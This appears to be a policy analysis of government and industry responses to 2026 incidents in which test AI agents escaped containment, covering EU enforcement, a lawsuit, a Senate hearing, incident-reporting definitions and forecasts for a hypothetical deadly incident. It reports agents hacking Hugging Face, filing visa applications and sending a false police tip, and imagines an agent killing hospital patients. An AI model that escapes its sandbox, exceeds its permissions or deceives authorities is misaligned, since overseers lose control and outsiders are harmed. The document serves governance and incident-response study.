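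The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but it is unclear whether the Act required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

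In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but as late as December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, to begin that month or in January. Each company could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the EU AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers doubted the Act could apply to the incidents. According to Bloomberg's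 sources, the Commission may argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

The Commission gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the Act had already set that date. As with China's Civil Code after the gene-edited babies, officials could respond with legislation that was already under way.

### The lawsuit and the Senate hearing

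On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised access to computers. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI acknowledged that the breach was serious but called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports.

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer intentionally, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee the next day that criminal laws built around human intent are a poor fit for autonomous systems. He thought existing rules on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might apply, but expected years of confusing decisions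 if Congress left the matter to the courts. He urged senators to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under that proposal, OpenAI would probably have owed nothing extra for the Hugging Face attack unless a court treated the site as critical infrastructure.

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, favoured a simpler rule: "if you break it, you pay for it." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify.

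The senators disagreed mainly about China, and not along party lines. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate freely. The disagreement matters because a liability rule puts American companies at less of a disadvantage if Chinese companies face strict limits too.

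### A demand from the White House and a definition from three agencies

The federal government acted faster after the visa applications than it had after the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October, the day Anthropic contacted it, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". (The administration now calls advanced AI "super intelligence".) The task force named no statute or penalty, though Curi and colleagues described the demand as a mandate. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires such reports. The NIH had more leverage over gene therapists, because it could withhold grants from those who ignored its reporting rule, but most of them still ignored it.

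The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system through which companies can warn the government about breaches and other problems. The task force's 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

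A day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices, from monitoring for unexpected activity to notifying the government. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its tests in July without understanding how the agents had been using the server it had just repaired.

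The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so if a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data, the theft is not primarily a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

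By these definitions, the Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident, and so was the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet in May, weeks before any outsider was harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications qualify too. The false police tip is less certain because Anthropic had not ruled out submitting forms, though "implicit" policies would presumably include not lying to the police. Anthropic's earlier cases with Irregular are the hardest to classify because the models had instructions to attack, and the operators mistakenly connected them to real targets. An escape attempt that Anthropic's new filter blocks would probably count as a near miss.

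This is much broader than California's threshold, but companies can legally ignore it. Some of the work behind it predates the breach. A 2025 government plan had prompted a federal workshop on handling AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended on 14 May, two days after the first note appeared on OpenAI's server. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November, along with plans to update the agency's general guidelines on computer security incidents. The agencies could publish within a week of the October disclosures because specialists had already been working on the problem, as John Kingdon's theory would lead one to expect.

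### Seven recommendations for better reporting

GovAI, an AI policy think tank, published a brief on these gaps on 18 September, before the White House demanded disclosure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that policymakers:

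1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of identifying whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly;
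7. require developers to plan corrections, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the biggest difference in 2026. Nearly all the known incidents happened before a model's release or inside a company, and none clearly caused the kind of harm that triggers reporting under state laws. A rule covering near misses could have required OpenAI to report what its team saw in May, if the team had recognised it as reportable. Regulators would have to set the threshold carefully, because models often probe the limits of their test environments, and an agency that received a report of every attempt might miss the important ones.

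An independent investigation would address the limits of the METR and Redwood inquiry because OpenAI would not get to choose which week the investigators examined. The EU does not require such an investigation even when a company has reported a serious incident. There is also a concrete case for better identification. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but five days passed between its announcement and OpenAI's admission. If the intruders had belonged to a company with poorer monitoring, or one that preferred to say nothing, the public might still not know that AI agents were responsible.

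Preserving data matters because the main evidence about an agent's behaviour is the record of its actions and written reasoning. OpenAI could reconstruct most of the attack from those records. But the security team's first repair wiped the original message board as a side effect, and a less thorough company might have lost the evidence permanently.

### When a candid report becomes evidence

Hoefer supports better reporting but sees a legal risk for companies that do it. A good report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Other developers need those facts to avoid repeating the failure, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use them against the company. OpenAI published an unusually frank account in August, including the warning its staff had missed in May, and in September it faced a lawsuit about the breach.

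A company that must pay for the damage its agents do therefore has a reason to contain them better, but also a reason to word its reports vaguely or to avoid searching old transcripts for incidents that no victim has noticed. Anthropic found the false police tip only because it looked. The need to attract investors also creates similar pressure, even without a lawsuit. Gene therapy researchers admitted in 2000 that reports of deaths could frighten investors, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in the same month it disclosed the visa applications.

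Aviation offers one way to reduce the conflict. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported promptly. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. A similar system for AI companies could cover a blocked escape attempt or a misconfigured sandbox, but probably not a breach like the one at Hugging Face, because it harmed another company.

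A safe harbour could also stop courts from using a company's report as evidence while leaving the company liable for the conduct it reported. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, so it would have had its own evidence for a claim even if a court could not use anything OpenAI told regulators. Philadelphia's police, however, had only a message in a spam folder, with nothing in it to show that a machine had written it.

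## What the record predicts for a serious AI incident

The AI agents that escaped in 2026 caused no known deaths. A serious incident would cause deaths, or large damage in more than one country, and be traceable by investigators to an AI system. Suppose that in 2027 an agent in an American company's internal test gets onto the internet. While looking for computing power to finish its task, it hacks a firm that runs hospital prescribing software and corrupts the records of drug doses. Eleven patients in the United States and Germany die before staff notice, and the damage comes to $2 billion. Within ten days, investigators confirm from the American company's records that its agent was responsible.

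The past cases support a prediction for each stage of the response. There are too few of them to calculate frequencies, so the percentages are rough judgments:

| Stage | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The company stops the work involved within a week, but no halt covers all the leading American developers in the next six months | 85% | The company continues similar tests, or its main competitors all stop training new models for a month or more |
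| Inquiry | Within six months, investigators find a written warning from before the deaths, and another company discloses similar incidents | 80% | Investigators with full access find no such warning, or no other company discloses anything similar |
| Rules | Within a year, the US government requires companies to report control incidents, with penalties | 60% | After a year, such reports are still voluntary or carry no penalty |
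| Treaty | The United States and China sign no binding limits on AI development within two years | 90% | They sign such limits |
| Trust | Negative views of AI rise at once, then lose at least half of the rise within a year | 55% | The same question, asked before, just after and a year later, shows no rise or a lasting one |
| Research direction | Over two years, work on containing and monitoring agents grows faster than other AI research, and AI investment holds up | 75% | Containment research grows no faster, or AI investment falls while other technology spending does not |
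| Loosening | Within five years, some voluntary measures lapse without new evidence of safety, while duties set in law remain | 70% | All the voluntary measures survive, or legislators repeal the duties |

### The halt and the inquiry

After an accident, companies and regulators usually stop the people involved and let others continue. The FDA closed the trials at Penn's gene therapy institute in 2000, while work with the same kind of vector went on elsewhere. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in 2023, while Waymo expanded. In 1974, biologists appealed to their whole field because they had no accident to investigate and so could not narrow the problem to one laboratory.

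A wider halt is possible if investigators find a flaw that competitors share. After the leukaemia cases, the FDA stopped a whole class of gene therapy trials in 2003. The AI equivalent would be a halt to all tests in which agents practise hacking, while most training and nearly all commercial use would continue.

Investigators can find a warning after almost any accident, so the prediction counts only warnings written before the deaths. Several past cases meet that test. An engineer had described in writing the fault behind the Three Mile Island accident, Penn's researchers had recorded severe liver toxicity in earlier patients, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed the agents' messages in May 2026. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a writer with a background in counterterrorism argues that signs of danger are often visible, but nobody puts them together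 in a way that prompts action.

Other organizations are less certain to disclose problems of their own. Some did after both Jesse Gelsinger's death and the Hugging Face breach, but nobody died in the breach. After eleven deaths, a competitor's lawyers might advise it not to look for similar problems in its own systems.

### New rules, and why a treaty is unlikely

A duty to report incidents is the most likely new rule because officials have already done most of the preparation. Federal agencies have defined a control incident, and Congress could build on state reporting laws. In John Kingdon's terms, the solution already exists, and a serious incident could supply the problem that politicians cannot ignore.

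Confidence is only 60% because American legislators have often done nothing after a death. Congress passed no law to protect research subjects in the years after Gelsinger died, and none on self-driving cars after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. In both cases agencies could act under powers they already had. No federal agency clearly has such powers over AI developers, so a binding rule would probably require an act of Congress.

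Other governments would start from different positions. The deaths in Germany would fit the EU's definition of a serious incident, but the company could argue that the law exempts research. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), so Chinese officials could treat the incident as a kind of emergency they had already planned for.

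The imagined incident meets two of the five conditions that seem to favour an international agreement, because it has a clear cause and does harm in two countries. It lacks another, an institution that both the United States and China accept. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that in 2026 China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States relied on executive power and company proposals. An agreement to warn other countries about escaped AI agents, like the one on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, is much more likely than limits on development.

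### Trust, research and the later loosening

The prediction about trust is little better than a coin toss because nuclear polls suggest a brief effect after Fukushima but perhaps a longer one after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. One reason to expect a brief effect after an AI incident is that people who use AI at work or at home can weigh the news against their own experience.

The prediction about research rests mainly on the CT scanner accidents of 2009, which led manufacturers to put more work into safety. Like those manufacturers, AI companies have customers who still want the product, and they have not fully used the safer methods available to them. OpenAI, for example, had software to monitor agents' reasoning but did not run it on its hacking tests.

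Voluntary measures tend to disappear first because companies can drop them without permission, while legal powers such as the FDA's over gene therapy trials tend to last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a period without incidents as only weak evidence that governments could relax an agreed limit on AI development. Safety under the limit does not show that development would be safe without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

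Simple counts of incidents would also mislead officials. The same paper cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors, so a rise in fraud could mask an improvement in containment. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the weakened bacteria of the 1970s. *E. coli* K-12 stayed much the same from year to year, but two safe years with one AI model are little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

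### Where the comparison with genetics may fail

Hatz reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and argues that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to know that an old policy would not work for AI. Five differences between AI and genetics matter most.

AI developers raise money from investors and customers, so no single funder has as much control over them as the NIH had over biologists. This makes a field-wide halt less likely than it was in 1974. Governments may instead be able to exert control through the data centres and specialised chips that large models need. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that AI which needs large resources and physical equipment might suit a governance system like the one for nuclear technology, and that AI which is easy to obtain but very risky might suit one like that for genetic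 engineering.

Rivalry may make a pause in AI harder to sustain than the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Biologists who paused risked losing a discovery to a colleague, while an AI company may lose its customers, and governments fear losing a military advantage. Even the 1974 pause did not restrain the Soviet Union, which was secretly building a biological weapons programme that later used the same techniques.

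A clinical hold works because doctors can stop giving a treatment. A company can likewise switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back one that people have downloaded. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left known viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. If the hospital agent had run on a downloadable model, the company's halt would have stopped only the copies on its own servers.

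**Attribution.** Pathologists could examine Gelsinger's body and find the virus. In the imagined case, the company's records identify the agent, but a company with poor monitoring might have no such records. AI's role would be even harder to show if someone had used it to help design a pathogen. The pathogen might carry no sign that AI was involved, and governments still dispute where Covid-19 came from. If nobody can show that AI caused the deaths, every prediction listed after the halt in the table becomes weaker.

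European regulators took almost eighteen months to issue new guidance after the TGN1412 drug trial, which was quick compared with the other past cases. In that time, AI developers would probably have replaced the models involved in an incident. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that the incident could also move faster than people can respond. A rule that names a particular model or method may be out of date when it takes effect, which favours broad duties such as reporting.

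The prediction about earlier warnings depends least on these differences. People overlook written warnings in nuclear plants, hospitals and software companies alike.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want AI researchers to restrain themselves often cite the 1975 meeting at Asilomar. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that an earlier comparison with AI found real similarities, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an AI conference at the same site. According to its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), researchers and entrepreneurs met in small groups to look for principles they could all accept. They produced 23 voluntary principles.

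In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading developers carried on. The biologists of 1974 had asked for a much narrower halt, and some were giving up their own experiments. Most signers of the 2023 letter had no control over the training they wanted to stop.

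Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to the model itself. They argue that the 2017 organisers let invited experts and industry define the problem, left out prominent critics of AI companies, and drew attention away from existing harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, to speculative future ones. The charge of speculation is weaker now that agents have escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Their objection to industry control has become stronger, since OpenAI and Anthropic largely set the scope of the 2026 inquiries into their own agents.

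Paul Berg had similar doubts about industry. Blue and Hogan quote his 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-regulation. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports his observation that most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas most AI scientists work for companies.

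The Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to include a wider range of people than the original conference, and made AI in biotechnology one of its five themes. According to Rice Magazine, the historian Luis Campos opened the meeting by describing three conflicting ways people remember the 1975 conference. Some remember it as responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of good science, and others as an elite attempt to avoid regulation.

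Over the next three months participants drafted 27 "entreaties", each endorsed by at least a tenth of those attending, but the wider group did not agree on one joint statement. One entreaty proposes levels of access to the data behind biological AI models, inspired by laboratory safety levels. Because the threshold for endorsement was so low, two contradictory entreaties could both pass. The NIH could base its Guidelines on the 1975 statement because the organisers had given it a single set of recommendations.

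Two parts of the 1970s approach would still transfer well, and the first is a short list of experiments to defer. Anthropic acted alone when it turned off live internet access for its internal tests in October 2026. If all the leading developers agreed not to run hacking tests on internet-connected systems until outsiders had checked their sandboxes, that would be much closer to what Berg's committee did.

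The other is the use of two independent barriers, as in the 1976 Guidelines. For its hacking test, OpenAI reduced the models' own safeguards. This left the sandbox as the main barrier, and it failed. A developer following the 1976 approach would have had to make the sandbox much stronger before reducing the safeguards.

### Would a disaster make strong rules possible?

Some people expect a serious AI incident to make strong rules possible. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China makes binding international rules nearly impossible for now, but that a crisis could briefly change this by making inaction unacceptable. They cite the treaties adopted after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the bank rules introduced after the 2007–08 financial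 crisis, and the strengthening of national cyber authorities after the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks.

These examples show that a crisis can produce new institutions, but they are little help in estimating how often one does, because the writers mostly chose crises that did. The study of 85 countries found no general tendency for unusually severe disasters to bring more reform. Wilkinson and colleagues partly agree. They treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a cautionary tale and argue that a crisis leads to good governance only if people have prepared for it.

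Others doubt that any useful warning will come. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a hostile AI much more capable than humans would give no warning, because people would already have lost by the time they noticed it. Any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack.

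There is precedent for that reaction. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans in 1957, the United States sped up. Within a year Congress had passed a law putting large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. Lawfare argues that the Hugging Face breach also worked as a product demonstration because it showed how capable OpenAI's agents were, though Lawfare does not accuse the company of planning this. But the company pauses and federal guidance that followed suggest that at least some developers and officials took the breach as a warning about control.

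*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little slowing. In a simplified version of its argument, two developers race to build a very powerful system. Let $p$ be the chance that the winning system is safe, $W$ the value of winning, $S$ the value of coming second, and $D$ the cost of a disaster, which both sides would suffer. The expected results are

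$$\text{winner: } pW-(1-p)D \qquad\qquad \text{loser: } pS-(1-p)D$$

The advantage of winning is the difference, $p(W-S)$. The harm from a disaster cancels out, so even if an accident convinced both sides that a disaster would be ten times worse than they had thought, each would still gain just as much by coming first.

The result is worse if each side thinks its own system is safer. The advantage of winning then becomes

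$$p_{\text{own}}W-p_{\text{rival}}S+(p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{rival}})D$$

which grows as $D$ grows. Suppose winning is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing, and a developer puts the chance of safety at 90% for its own system and 80% for its rival's. The advantage of winning is 100 if a disaster costs 100, and 190 if it costs 1,000. A frightening accident has given the developer more reason to hurry.

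The argument assumes that someone will finish the race. If both developers could stop, and each could check that the other had stopped, a larger $D$ would make stopping more attractive. The paper also allows that a warning shot would help if it were severe enough to prompt outside measures, such as making developers liable for the harm they cause. So an accident is more likely to slow a race if governments can already verify a halt or impose liability.

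Another reply is that oil spills and drug trials are the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas an AI that escaped human control could kill them along with everyone else. On this view, once they understand the danger, they will treat AI as seriously as a possible war, even if nobody has died yet. Governments did understand the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

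Governments' next steps were less encouraging. According to Hatz, American and Soviet leaders seriously discussed international control between 1944 and 1951, when proposals that would normally have looked naive got a hearing, but they failed to agree. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* notes that effective treaties came only after two decades of escalation and the near miss of the Cuban missile crisis. Covid-19 also endangered leaders personally, putting Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital. Governments took drastic emergency measures, but they were slow to reach a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out of it. Personal danger seems to get leaders' attention without giving them a reason to trust their rivals.

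The response to an AI incident could also be too strong or aimed at the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to confront Iraq gained enough influence to bring about a war, though Iraq had not carried out the attacks. As in Kingdon's theory, the people with a plan ready prevailed, but their plan was the wrong one. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* suggests that an AI disaster on that scale could likewise empower a faction whose policies have little to do with what went wrong, and that the faction might carry them out badly.

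The biological record contains both targeted and overly broad responses. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA stopped only the gene therapy trials that worried it, whereas the White House's suspension of pathogen research in 2025 also held up work on tuberculosis. After an AI disaster, officials are more likely to overreach if they write the rules before anyone has established the cause.

### What governments and companies could prepare

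People who hope for a warning shot and people who distrust the idea mostly agree that work should start before one happens. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* suggests hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead, since policymakers may pay attention for reasons other than a disaster.

The best evidence that it helps to draft rules before an incident comes from Chernobyl, after which negotiators used the IAEA's existing voluntary guidelines as a starting text. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaty texts in separate parts that governments could adopt quickly, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks. Chatham House says a United Nations office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty.

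The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) calls for legislation that is ready to pass, and for legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. The FDA already has a similar power, the clinical hold, which it can limit to particular trials. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want to go much further and build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt advanced AI development worldwide. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that people who disagree should still want the ability to order one. An agency with that much power could misuse it. To guard against the kind of mistake made after 2001, a draft law could require officials to publish the evidence linking each measure to the cause of the incident, and let emergency powers expire unless legislators renew them.

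Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system for reporting AI incidents, based on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a structured argument that the model does not pose certain extreme risks, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate and require every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

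Under this definition, a problem can count as an incident before anyone is hurt. If OpenAI had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, that claim would have failed on 26 May 2026, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so it would have missed this incident and most of the others that year. He notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of argument for models they use internally.

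Governments also need to agree on which incidents to tell one another about. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequence of eight criteria for sorting incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination, those that call for an alert, and those that need no international response. Three kinds of event go straight to international coordination even if nobody has been harmed: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and loss of the developer's control. The World Health Organization likewise requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

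For other incidents, assessors ask whether several small events share a cause, how severe the combined harm is, and whether it is spreading across borders. A near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems leads to an alert. When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents, five qualified for coordination, two for an alert and three for neither. The hospital incident would reach the top level as soon as the company knew it had lost control of its agent, possibly before anyone had connected the deaths.

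The criteria worked better for sudden events with an identifiable cause than for harm that builds up gradually. In one of the ten incidents, people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would have reached the severity threshold, so the researchers had to assess the images as a group. The researchers were also judging their own framework, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They suggest exercises in which several organisations work through the same incident.

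Governments and companies could use such exercises to test the rest of their plans. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* urges people in AI policy to write down in detail what they would do if AI suddenly became the world's most urgent issue, because they would have no time to think then. Its author says some readers found such plans very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face breach. An exercise based on the hospital incident could check whether the company knows which official to call, whether that official can reach a counterpart in Germany, and whether anyone has the authority to switch the agent off.
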